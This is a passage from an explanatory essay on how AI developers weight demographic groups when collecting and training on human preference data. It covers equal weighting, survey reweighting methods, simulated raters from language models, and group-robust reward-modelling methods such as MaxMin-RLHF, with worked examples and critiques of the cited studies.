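Equal weighting also has the problem that the result depends on how the analyst draws the categories. Suppose the majority consists of Christians and non-religious people who choose alike. If they count as two groups, A's average is (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.1)/3, or 0.5, which is a tie. If the analyst also separates Catholics from Protestants, the average rises to 0.55 and A wins, even though no one's preferences have changed.

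Weighting groups equally can give the same people very different shares depending on which list of groups is used. PRISM has eleven religious groups, one of which covers all Christians, so Christians would get 9% of the say. Pew's list also has eleven options, but four are Christian, so Christians would get 36%. Zheng and colleagues make the same objection to equal shares, because splitting a category gives its members more total weight even though nothing relevant about them has changed.

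Small categories can go unrepresented. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* sets quotas for its panels but none for "Other" or "Prefer not to say", so people with those labels have no guaranteed seats. Giving "Other" the same weight as "Christian" would not be much better, because the people in it may have nothing in common.

The worst-off rule is less sensitive to group boundaries, because splitting a group into parts that choose alike doesn't change the result. But the result can change if the parts choose differently. Suppose an analyst finds a subgroup of the majority that chooses A 95% of the time. B would suit only 5% of that subgroup, while A suits 10% of the minority, so the rule switches to A.

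Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, prove a related result about software that reconstructs faces from blurry pictures. Under one definition of fairness, the software should be equally likely to keep a face in its original group, whichever group that is. Suppose it does this 80% of the time for white people, South Asians and East Asians. If it turns some South Asians into East Asians, those errors still count as successes for Asians as a whole, so the rate for Asians is above 80%. The software therefore can't be fair both when Asians are counted as one group and when they are counted as two, unless it can tell the two groups apart perfectly. But choosing a face at random, in proportion to how likely it is given the blurry picture, preserves the original demographic proportions under any grouping. Drawing a rater at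 random has a similar advantage, because each group's influence equals its share of the pool however the groups are defined.

The number of groups can also affect people whose own category stays the same. In a case study of assigning residents to offices, *Individual and group fairness in geographical partitioning* (2025) reports that fairness constraints raised Asian residents' median travel distance by 60.9% when the model used seven groups and by 32.9% when it used three.

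Using ever finer categories does not solve the problem. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) observes that if everyone is in a group of their own, unfairness between groups is just unfairness between individuals. By the same reasoning, giving each group equal weight would then mean giving each person equal weight. A developer who wants to protect groups therefore has to justify a particular list of groups, for example by showing that those groups have distinct needs that the system has neglected.

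### Should experts or the people most affected count for more?

All four rules ignore differences between individuals in the same group. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether AI developers should give more weight to experienced or highly rated raters, which ordinary democratic voting forbids. Developers probably should do so for questions of fact. If raters judge independently and each is right with a known probability p, the best weight for each rater is ln(p/(1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time should then count about five times as much as one who is right 60% of the time.

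No accuracy figure exists for advice about a sick mother. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine the argument that, because experts can't prove their values correct, the people affected should choose. They find it incomplete. Democratic procedures also rest on values that some people may reasonably reject, such as the equality of votes. People who disagree deeply may also agree on too little to guide a chatbot. Steingrüber and Baum favor combining expert judgment with public input, at least in some settings.

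*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to people's aspirations, adds that majorities have often supported discriminatory norms, so a legitimate process can still produce a bad norm. This is a good reason to rule out some responses, such as those that demean a minority, however people vote. It doesn't help much in choosing between responses A and B, which are both decent advice.

Weighting people by what they have at stake seems more promising than weighting them by identity. A secular woman who cares for a frail parent has more at stake in this advice than a devout man whose parents are healthy. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) defends this approach as a way to stop a large, barely affected group from overriding a small group that bears the consequences. In the example, B wins if each minority member has more than 4.5 times as much at stake as each majority member, but it would be very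 hard to tell whether the true ratio is 3 or 6. The paper acknowledges that people may exaggerate their stakes and that measuring stakes in money can miss dignity or irreversible harm.

### Giving different users different answers

The model can give each group a different answer. If majority users get A and minority users get B, 70% of the majority and 90% of the minority get the response they would have chosen. That is 72% of all users. Compared with one person, one vote, the majority does equally well and the minority does far better. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner.

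Letting users choose between assistants also weakens the complaint that developers impose their values on them. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. They argue that this isn't coercion if the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop, but it could be if everyone has to shop through that assistant. This argument depends on real competition between systems with different values.

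However, the 72% applies only if the chatbot knows each user's group, and even then 30% of the majority and 10% of the minority get the wrong response. Guessing what people want based on their religion would also be essentialist. It would be better to ask the user what their family expects. Halpern and colleagues warn that even accurate personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

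Some decisions can't be split between separate systems for different groups. Two people competing for the same job need a reward model that judges their reference letters by the same standard. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that a national government could run separate systems for different citizens, and they worry that AI systems built for different groups could come into conflict.

They also suggest putting several typical answers into one response. A chatbot could describe both hiring help and moving home, and explain why people choose each. For the user with the sick mother, this is probably better than any of the four rules. A developer would still have to decide how many answers to include and how large a group must be for its preferred answer to appear.

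## Can sampling, weighting or simulated raters fill the gaps?

After deciding how much each group should count, a developer still has to make the data match that decision. Survey researchers have methods for recruiting people and for weighting their answers afterwards, which can give a group its intended share of the data. But weighting can't add information about people nobody asked. Some researchers have tried to get that information from language models by having them answer as members of the missing group.

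### Quotas and oversampling

A quota reserves seats for a group in proportion to its share of the target population, within some tolerance. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* applied quotas to PRISM's raters on seven traits at once, including ethnicity and religion, with a tolerance of 10% either way. Its panel had 145 members, the most that could meet all the quotas, although almost 1,400 raters were available. On a panel that size, a group with 10% of the population would get 14 or 15 seats, but a group with 1% would be entitled to between 1.3 and 1.6. No whole number falls in that range, so the quota can't be met unless the developer rounds the limits.

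A quota controls how many members of a group take part, but not which ones. If the Muslims on a recruitment site are mostly young graduates, a quota for Muslims will mostly collect the preferences of young graduates. Quotas also can't add languages that the task excludes. PRISM's task was only in English, so no quota could have produced non-English comparisons, which make up 66% of those Zhang and colleagues collected for Community Alignment.

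Oversampling means recruiting more members of a small group than its population share would justify. The analyst then gives each member a smaller weight, so that the group as a whole still counts in proportion to its size:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the raters

The same formula can also correct a shortfall, by giving members of an underrepresented group a larger weight.

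### Thirty raters who should have been 150

Suppose a group is 10% of the population but supplies only 30 of 1,500 raters, or 2%. Each of those 30 raters gets a weight of 0.10/0.02 = 5, and each of the others gets 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. The weights add up to 1,500, and the group now has 10% of the total.

Unequal weights make the overall results less precise. The effective sample size measures this loss, and *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) gives the usual formula:

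effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the squared weights add up to about 1,990, so the effective sample size is 1,500²/1,990, or about 1,130. The table compares this sample with two others of the same size. The last column is the 95% margin of error for a question on which the group is evenly split.

| Group members among 1,500 raters | Weight of each member | Weight of everyone else | Effective sample size | Margin of error for the group |
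|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (shortfall) | 5 | 0.92 | 1,130 | ±18 points |
| 150 (proportional) | 1 | 1 | 1,500 | ±8 points |
| 300 (oversampled) | 0.5 | 1.125 | 1,410 | ±6 points |

Weighting does not reduce the margin of error in the first row, because the group's results still come from 30 people. It also means that one member who changes their mind moves the population estimate by a third of a percentage point, five times as much as before. If two or three of the 30 misread the instructions, weighting magnifies the effect of their mistakes.

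Oversampling reduces overall precision far less and gives the developer much more information about the group. Recruiting another 270 members at PRISM's rate of just under £10 each would cost about £2,700, plus the cost of finding them.

Weighting may also fail to change which response wins. In the earlier example, most of the majority picks response A (hire help) and most of the minority picks B. With only 30 minority raters, A's share of wins would rise to about 69% and its lead to 0.79. Weighting restores the 64% and 0.58 of a proportional pool, but the reward model still scores A higher.

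For a group with no raters, the weighting formula divides by zero. The developer must recruit some members, merge the group with another, or admit that the data don't cover it.

### What happened to PRISM's census samples

PRISM's British and American samples fell short of the census figures they were meant to match, for reasons Kirk and colleagues explain in an appendix. Prolific had matched simplified totals for each trait, but not for combinations of age, ethnicity and gender. When a place took too long to fill, such as one for someone over 65, Prolific gave it to a person from another group. Cyberattacks also interrupted some participants, who returned to finish after the system had given their places to others. The British sample was fairly close to the census, but the American one had too many white and middle-aged people.

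The researchers tried to correct both samples by selecting a subset of the participants. They calculated how many people a sample of 300 should contain from each combination of age, gender and ethnicity, then selected that many, or everyone available if there were too few. The target for Black women aged 18 to 24 was 0.83 people, and there were no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to select.

This left 230 of the 386 Americans and 243 of the 341 Britons. The remaining gaps were within about 7 percentage points, which Kirk and colleagues equate to 10 to 15 misallocated people per sample. The British sample still had too few people over 65. The American sample still had too many white people and too few in "Other", a category that combined Hispanic, Indigenous and Middle Eastern participants with everyone else outside the main groups.

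Some of the losses came from an earlier step, in which the researchers left out people without a balanced set of conversations. They also left out anyone who had withheld demographic details, and all non-binary participants, because the census figures had no matching category. The procedure was meant to make the samples more representative, but it removed one small group entirely. Kirk and colleagues also recognize that a smaller sample is likely to match the population less well on unmeasured traits, such as political views.

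### Matching several traits at once

Raking adjusts raters' weights to match the population on one trait at a time. Suppose a developer wants half the total weight to go to women and 60% to people aged 50 or over. The developer first scales the weights of women and men to match the gender target, then scales the weights of the two age groups to match the age target. The second step changes the gender balance, so the developer repeats both steps until the totals stay close to both targets.

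| Total weight | Women under 50 | Women 50+ | Men under 50 | Men 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before raking | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| After matching gender | 37.5 | 12.5 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| After matching age | 21.2 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 34.3 |
| After repeating until stable | 22.4 | 27.6 | 17.6 | 32.4 |

Raking needs only the population totals for each trait, known as the margins. This is its main attraction, because population figures for combinations of more than two or three traits are rarely available, according to *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media* (2019). But raking keeps whatever association between the traits existed among the raters. If older women are really 32% of the population, the table's result is wrong even though both margins are right. A combination with no raters also stays empty, since zero multiplied by any factor is zero.

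Post-stratification solves the first of these problems by applying the weight formula to every combination of traits, or cell. Older women make up 32% of the population and 10 of the 100 raters, so each would get a weight of 3.2. *balance* (2023), which describes a weighting software package, recommends raking as the fallback when only margins are known. Post-stratification also needs raters in every cell, and most of PRISM's possible cells are empty, so an analyst would have to drop traits or merge groups before calculating any weights.

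Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, handles thin cells by predicting what their members would choose. It has three steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts people's choices from their traits, using partial pooling, which pulls estimates based on few people toward the wider average.
2. Use the model to predict the choices of every cell in the population, including cells with no raters.
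3. Average the predictions, weighting each cell by its share of the population.

As a formula, the last step is

population estimate = sum over cells of (cell's share of the population × predicted choice)

MRP could estimate the preferences of Asian women aged 45 to 54, a group missing from PRISM, by combining the responses of other Asian women with those of other people that age. The estimate would be wrong if the missing group had preferences that neither set of people shared.

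*Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) compared a related model-based method with raking and ordinary post-stratification. The model-based estimates were generally more precise, especially for small groups, while raking could give highly variable results. But pulling a small group's estimate toward the average hides some of how that group differs. Suppose one of ten minority raters picks A, the overall figure is 69%, and groups typically differ by about 10 points. Partial pooling would then estimate that 38% of the minority prefers A, rather than 10%, which is less accurate if the group really is that unusual.

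All three weighting methods assume that raters in a cell choose much as other people in that cell would, and they help only if the traits used for weighting are related to those choices. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* cites a Korean simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced error. Age seems worth including for AI preferences, given the HUMAINE results, but nobody has shown which other traits would remove the most error. The choice of target population also matters. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) warns that weighting a sample of AI users to resemble all adults can add bias.

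### Copying the underrepresented raters

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, brought post-stratification into AI training. PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication) copies judgments from underrepresented groups until the proportions are about right, instead of attaching weights to the data. The analyst calculates the post-stratification weights, multiplies them all by a convenient constant, and rounds each to a whole number of copies.

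Rounding a weight to a whole number of copies can change a group's share of the data. In the example of the 30 raters, each group member's weight is 5.44 times that of any other rater. Including each member's judgments five times would give the group 9.3% of the data instead of 10%.

The researchers tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets, using 12 human judgments of each about whether it was offensive. They then invented two equally common types of people. Type A was less likely than the real raters to call a tweet offensive and type B was more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. They simulated judgments from both types and trained classifiers on four versions of the data:

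- a representative set, with six judgments of each type per tweet
- an unbalanced set, with six from type A and three from type B
- a more unbalanced set, with nine from type A and three from type B
- an adjusted set, which started from the first unbalanced set and included the three type B judgments twice.

Suppose 30% of type A and 70% of type B find a tweet offensive. The representative share is then 50%. In the two unbalanced sets, the share would be about 43% and 40%, and copying the type B judgments restores it to 50%.

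The classifier's estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive were about as accurate with the adjusted data as with the representative data. They were worse with the unbalanced data, and the error grew as the two types moved further apart. But the F1 score, a common measure of whether yes-or-no predictions are correct, hardly differed between the four versions, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed that the unbalanced data made the estimates worse or that the adjustment corrected them.

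PAIR did not clearly help with hate speech, which was much rarer in the data and gave unstable results. It looked more promising on the tweets on which the original raters were most evenly split.

Eckman and colleagues' simulation also drew every judgment independently, so its data contain no individual raters with habits of their own. In real data, copying 30 people's judgments five times also repeats their individual quirks. The smaller type made up half of the simulated population, whereas a religious minority might make up only 2% of a real one.

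### Weighting HUMAINE's results

HUMAINE, Prolific's comparison of 28 language models, combines oversampling with a form of MRP. Petrova and colleagues recruited separately for each of 22 demographic groups and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each. Someone who was young, Hispanic and a Democrat could take part three times, once for each group.

To describe the population, the researchers took their adjustments for raters' age, ethnicity and politics and averaged them using population shares:

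population score = general skill + (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average political adjustment) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. Because the adjustments are added together, the formula needs only the margins, meaning the shares for each trait taken separately. The paper describes all the weights as census data, but neither country's census includes a question about party, so the political shares must come from another source.

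Weighting can leave a model's overall score almost unchanged even when groups disagree about the model. Suppose a model's adjustment is +0.3 among the youngest third of the sample, zero in the middle third and −0.3 among the oldest third, so the average is zero. Weighting the sample to match a population that is 30% young, 30% middle-aged and 40% old lowers the average only to −0.03. The weighted ranking summarizes the whole population better, but finding out what older people like still requires looking at their results separately.

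### Training on weighted preferences

HUMAINE ranks finished models but doesn't train any. Nobody seems to have published a test of a separate reward model trained on demographically weighted comparisons. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* comes closest, but it uses Direct Preference Optimization on PRISM's data.

The researchers used an algorithm designed for citizens' assemblies, which sets up a lottery among all the panels that meet the quotas and maximizes the chance of selection for the people least likely to be picked. They trained one model on the choices of a single panel drawn from this lottery, and another on the choices of all the raters, each weighted by their chance of selection. They compared these with a model trained on PRISM's rebalanced American sample, one trained on all the raters without weights, and one with no preference training. GPT-5.2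 ranked the five models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed principles written by a representative American panel.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average number of rivals beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quota panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| Rebalanced American sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
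| None | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, and the panel's model beat it 61.8% of the time. Weighting therefore had a detectable but very small effect. Part of that effect may not be demographic, because the weighting also corrected for how many comparisons each rater made.

The panel's larger advantage is hard to interpret. The paper proves that the weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could produce, so if representativeness were the main reason for the panel's success, weighting should have captured much of the benefit. Dataset size is another possible explanation, since the table shows that models trained on fewer comparisons did better. All the models received the same number of training updates, so training passed over the panel's data about 20 times and the full dataset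 only twice. The models ranked in the same order when the researchers cut the panel's updates by more than a third, but that still left about 12 passes over the panel's data.

The comparison doesn't include a model trained on 145 randomly chosen raters, which would help settle the question. The researchers also drew only one panel, and their confidence intervals don't account for how results might vary with a different draw. Although the quotas described American adults, only 56 of the panel's members came from PRISM's American study.

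Demographic weights also miss differences between individuals. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained an unweighted reward model on PRISM's comparisons and then estimated how each of 1,394 participants used the rating slider. Correcting for these habits reduced the error in predicting people's scores by 8.6%. Raj tested six characteristics, including age, gender, region and education, and found only one statistically reliable link to the habits. Gender explained 1.8% of the variation in how high people's scores were in general, a difference that would cancel out when the same person compares two responses.

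### Language models in place of missing raters

Simulated raters seem to provide new answers from people who never took part, which weighting can't do. A researcher tells a language model to answer as, for example, a 60-year-old Muslim woman and records its answer as if she had given it. Researchers call this "silicon sampling" when they use it for surveys. Simulating a rater differs from telling a reward model who the user is, which had very little effect in Yang's audit.

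In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 human participants. They covered 16 identities, such as Black women, non-binary people and people with impaired vision, and collected 100 written answers to each question from each group. They also asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it, to test whether the models sounded more like the group itself or like outsiders' idea of it.

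When models were asked what it is like to have a given identity in America, their answers as non-binary people were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers than to non-binary people's own on 16 of 24 measurements. The count was 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 23 of 24 for white people. In an answer about immigration, one model playing a person with impaired vision mentioned being unable to see the border. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that text mentioning a group often comes from people outside it, and text by its members seldom says who wrote it.

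The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. The two GPT models tended to use only three of five possible answer categories in 100 attempts. Increasing the randomness of the output did not solve this, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers varied in meaning as much as people's did. In some cases, names worked better than labels. For example, a prompt with a name common among Black Americans often produced answers closer to those of Black participants than a prompt with the words "Black person" did.

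Lack of variety in simulated raters' choices would be especially damaging in a reward model. If 60% of a group prefers response B but its simulated members choose B 95% of the time, the gap between the model's scores for the two responses grows from about 0.4 to 2.9.

Wang and colleagues found no sign that models sounded like outsiders when judging whether posts were toxic or rewriting statements more positively, and they consider simulation more acceptable for these tasks. Later work with larger samples of ratings is less encouraging.

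*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had 23 open models rate the offensiveness, politeness and intimacy of texts that people from known demographic groups had already rated. It compared the distribution of each model's ratings with that of each group's, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. Without a profile, most models matched white raters best. In models trained to follow instructions, adding a profile moved the ratings slightly closer to the real ones for white people and men, but further away for Black people, Asian people and women.

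The harm was greatest for offensiveness, where telling a model to answer as a Black person moved its ratings about 0.3 points further from Black raters' on a five-point scale. The table shows why, using average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and profile | How the real group differed from all raters | How the profile changed the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
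| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Politeness, Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters, produced a false one for women, and reversed one for Asian raters. Larger models matched people better overall but did not make better use of the profiles. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, improved for every group when given a profile. But they started out less accurate, and much of the improvement came from correcting ratings that were generally too high or too low.

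Occhipinti and colleagues removed the rarest categories because these had too few human ratings for comparison, and their only racial groups are Asian, Black and white. The whole field has this problem, since researchers can't check a simulation of a group that hardly anyone has surveyed. The available evidence suggests caution. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes a Singaporean study in which simulated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

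### Getting the averages right and the people wrong

Simulated respondents can match a population's answers to every question and still not resemble real people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models answer 100 questions from each of two large American surveys. They compared full sets of answers to measure how far each real respondent was from the most similar simulated one. They divided this distance by the distance to the most similar other human, using the respondents who were hardest to match, so a second human sample would score about 1.

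The language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A simple program that drew each answer independently from the human totals did better, with 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other. A statistical model that also learned which answers tend to go together scored 1.04 and 1.09. More powerful language models and longer reasoning narrowed the gap, but no setting tested did as well as the statistical model. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the simple program and the statistical model both learned from the same respondents they had to match. But it does show that anyone with a reasonable number of human answers can probably do better with statistics than with role-play.

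It may also help to ask a model what percentage of Malay Singaporeans would prefer response B, rather than have it simulate 100 of them. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models can describe how a group's answers are distributed better than they can reproduce that distribution by answering many times.

Some results are more favorable. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku (2026) gave language models a Taiwanese respondent's answers to some political questions and had them predict the answers to others. The models were right 52% of the time, within 6 percentage points of a conventional program trained on people from the same population. Accuracy was highest for attitudes toward political parties (67%) and lowest for sovereignty (23%). This method could help complete the records of raters who skipped questions,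 but it needs some answers from a real person.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models can estimate a group's average opinion better than human annotators can, even annotators from that group, because a model's estimates vary less than individual people's guesses. The paper says the conditions for this are common, but it also identifies cases where human judgment remains essential.

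This is compatible with the failures above. Suppose a simulation misses a group's true average by 10 percentage points. On an evenly divided question, a random sample of 25 members would typically miss by the same amount. The simulation would typically be more accurate than a sample of ten members and less accurate than a sample of 100. Repeating the simulation would not reduce its error, because the error is systematic. But nobody can tell whether that error is 5 points or 30 without asking some real members of the group.

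A small human sample is therefore most useful as a check on the simulation. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) treats a model's answers as predictions of human ratings that may be wrong, and corrects them with ratings from people whose group is known. In a simple version, suppose a model predicts that a group would prefer B in 55% of 10,000 comparisons. Members of the group then rate a random 300 of these and choose B 65% of the time, while the model had predicted 52% for the same 300. The analyst adds the 13-point difference to 55% and estimates 68% for the full set. This method makes good use of a small number of raters, but it can't correct the predictions for a group with no raters.

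None of these studies tested whether simulated members of a group choose between two chatbot responses as real members do. Until one does, developers have little reason to treat simulated choices as a minority's preferences. They would do better to use them to try out questions or find topics on which a group might disagree before paying people to answer.

### What to record when collecting the data

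Most of these tools depend on details that a developer can't recover later. The table lists what each one needs.

| Tool | What to record |
|---|---|
| Quotas and oversampling | The target for each group, how many people were invited, refused or dropped out, and which places went to someone else |
| Raking | Each rater's traits, in categories that convert to those of the census or reference survey |
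| Post-stratification | Each rater's full combination of traits, not just totals for the pool |
| Multilevel regression with post-stratification | The same combinations, a code for each rater, and detailed answers that allow regrouping |
| Weighted training or copying | The rater's code on every comparison, and how many comparisons each rater made |
| Simulated raters | The model, its version and the exact prompt, plus ratings of the same responses by real members of the group |

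A code identifying each rater is probably the cheapest item to include and the easiest to forget. Without it, an analyst can't tell whether 1,500 comparisons came from 30 Muslims or from one. Shared prompts, like those in Community Alignment, are also worth paying for because they let a researcher compare simulated answers with several real ones on the same text.

Simulated ratings need a permanent label. If a developer adds 270 simulated members to a group of 30 and the label disappears, the next analyst will see 300 raters and report a margin of error of 6 points instead of 18.

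## Can the training method protect small groups?

Weighting or copying a small group's comparisons makes them count for more, but a pooled reward model still gives each response a single score. Researchers have therefore tried changing the training method. Some train a separate reward model for each group, some focus on whichever group the model serves worst, and some penalize unequal treatment of groups. Other methods ignore demographic labels and use only the pattern of people's choices.

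### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty and colleagues, who showed that one reward model can't fit groups with distinct preferences, proposed MaxMin-RLHF as a remedy. The developer first trains a separate reward model on each group's comparisons, then tunes one policy to maximize

lowest average reward of any group − β × (distance from the starting model)

In each round, the algorithm calculates every group's average reward under the current policy, then updates the policy using only the reward model of the group with the lowest average. Once that group catches up, another may have the lowest average.

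Rewards from different models are not on a common scale. Raters' comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a developer can add any constant to one group's scores without changing how well they fit. That constant can decide which group looks worst off. In the case of the sick mother, the majority's model scores response A (hire help) 0.85 above B (move home), and the minority's scores B 2.20 above A. The developer could set either each group's less preferred response or its favorite to zero, and both conventions would fit the raters' choices equally well. With no drift penalty, the MaxMin policy answers A 72% of the time under the first convention and 28% of the time under the second.

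Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 playing each group. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the tuned policy's answer to the starting model's. Each cell gives the first group's figure, then the second's.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin | Pooled, groups equal in size | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
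| 2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

MaxMin scores 10 to 15 points higher than ten-to-one pooling for the smaller group, and the larger group does not appear to do worse. But MaxMin's reward models seem to have been trained on data from equal numbers of users in each group, so equal pooling is the fairer comparison. Against equal pooling, the smaller group gains only 2 to 8 points. The test used 50 instructions, which gives each figure a standard error of about 7 points.

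In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) also separated groups of preferences during reward learning. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. Their setting was controlled and free of noise, unlike data from real raters.

### When the worst-off group is also small

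A separate reward model for a small group has to learn from very little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated Chakraborty and colleagues' film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served both groups comparably only once the minority reached about 20%. A reward model's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a model trained on a group that supplies 1% of the data has about ten times the error of one trained on all of it.

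Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups weigh the same traits differently:

reward for a group = sum over traits of (the group's weight for the trait × how strongly the response shows it)

A shared layer of the reward model learns to measure the traits from everyone's comparisons, so each group's own comparisons only have to set a few weights. With the two responses about the sick mother, the shared layer might learn from all raters how strongly an answer appeals to family duty and how practical it is. The minority's data would then only need to show that duty matters more to them. The policy is then trained with the MaxMin objective, plus a penalty for relying on uncertain rewards.

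Mukherjee and colleagues compared the methods on film reviews and school math problems. The percentages show how often a policy's response was better by the minority's standards than one from a MaxMin policy trained on both groups' true preferences.

| Minority's share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared layer | Math, separate models | Math, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
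| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The advertised gain of "up to 20%" is the 20-point difference in the math task with a 5% minority. It is probably partly due to chance, since separate models did four times better with a 1% minority than with a 5% one. In the same task, separate models did better than the shared layer once the minority reached 15%. The shared layer therefore looks useful for very small groups, but it may do harm when a group has enough data of its own.

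The experiments also suit the method because all the preferences came from formulas and the groups always had something in common. Both liked short reviews, and both wanted correct answers to the math problems. A trait that matters only to a small religious group would have little influence on what the shared layer learns.

The theory is less reassuring than it appears. According to one of the paper's lemmas, every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows, however few comparisons the group supplies. That can't be right for a group with no comparisons, because its weights never enter the training loss, so any weights fit equally well. The proof bounds the total error across groups, with each group's error measured on its own comparisons, and then uses that total as a bound on each group's error across the whole dataset. A tiny group could have a large error and hardly affect the total.

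### Concentrating on the group with the highest loss

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds the worst-off rule to the loss function of Direct Preference Optimization. The method minimizes the highest average loss of any group, rather than the average loss over all comparisons as in ordinary training.

The algorithm gives each group a weight and repeats three steps:

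1. Draw a comparison and calculate its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of that rater's group by the exponential of the loss, scaled by a step size and adjusted for the group's size, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Update the policy, multiplying the size of the change by the group's weight.

A pooled model has an average loss of 0.62 on the majority's choices between A and B, and 0.96 on the minority's. If both groups start with a weight of 0.5 and the step size is 1, updating once for each group moves the weights to about 0.42 for the majority and 0.58 for the minority. If the losses stayed the same for five rounds, the minority would have 85% of the weight.

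With one score for everybody, this process minimizes the highest group loss by giving A and B the same score. Both groups then have a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing at random. The minority's loss is lower than before and the majority's is higher, but the model can't predict which response either group prefers.

Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by adding the group's name to the prompt, so each group can have its own answer. But then the majority becomes the "worst" group because its members disagree more among themselves. Even a perfect model has a loss of 0.61 on their choices, compared with 0.33 for the minority. Training would put more and more weight on the majority, even though its loss can't fall any further. The algorithm doesn't distinguish between a group the model neglects and a group whose members disagree, since both can have a high loss.

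The main test of the method used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question and country, the most popular answer counted as the winner and a random other answer as the loser, which removed disagreement within countries. The method improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. It put extra weight on the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the paper's order. Japan supplied the most questions. The method helps groups on which the model does poorly, which are not necessarily small.

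In simulations where the groups differed mainly in size, simple weighting by group size captured more of the benefit. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the worst group can lower average performance, and they offer a setting to control this tradeoff.

Their abbreviation, GRPO, is confusing because it also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common reinforcement learning method in which "group" means several responses to one prompt. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) modifies the reinforcement learning method for people whose rewards follow different distributions.

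### Groups that overlap

A young Muslim woman belongs to at least three groups, but she can receive only one answer. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten yes-or-no traits would take 1,024 policies, most of them with hardly any data. GLHF, the method of Brodkey and colleagues, instead keeps one policy per group and mixes the policies of all the groups a user belongs to. After each comparison, it adjusts the policies and mixing weights of all the rater's groups.

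This method also handles divided groups better. It evaluates a policy by whether some fixed alternative would beat it among the group's members, so disagreement within a group doesn't by itself count as neglect. The guarantee holds for every named group at once, but the error again grows as groups shrink. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the main error term is ten times larger than for the population as a whole.

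GLHF beat Nash learning in the coffee experiment described earlier, with a worst-group distortion of 1.08 against 1.28. Choosing among the four coffees at random scored 1.12, so most of GLHF's advantage over Nash learning could be had without any training. But on ratings generated by a language model, where two of the six options were factually wrong, random choice did much worse than either method.

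GLHF requires data on which groups people belong to, both in training and in use. A chatbot would have to ask users about their religion or infer it, even if the developer had excellent data on the raters.

### Fairness constraints on the reward model

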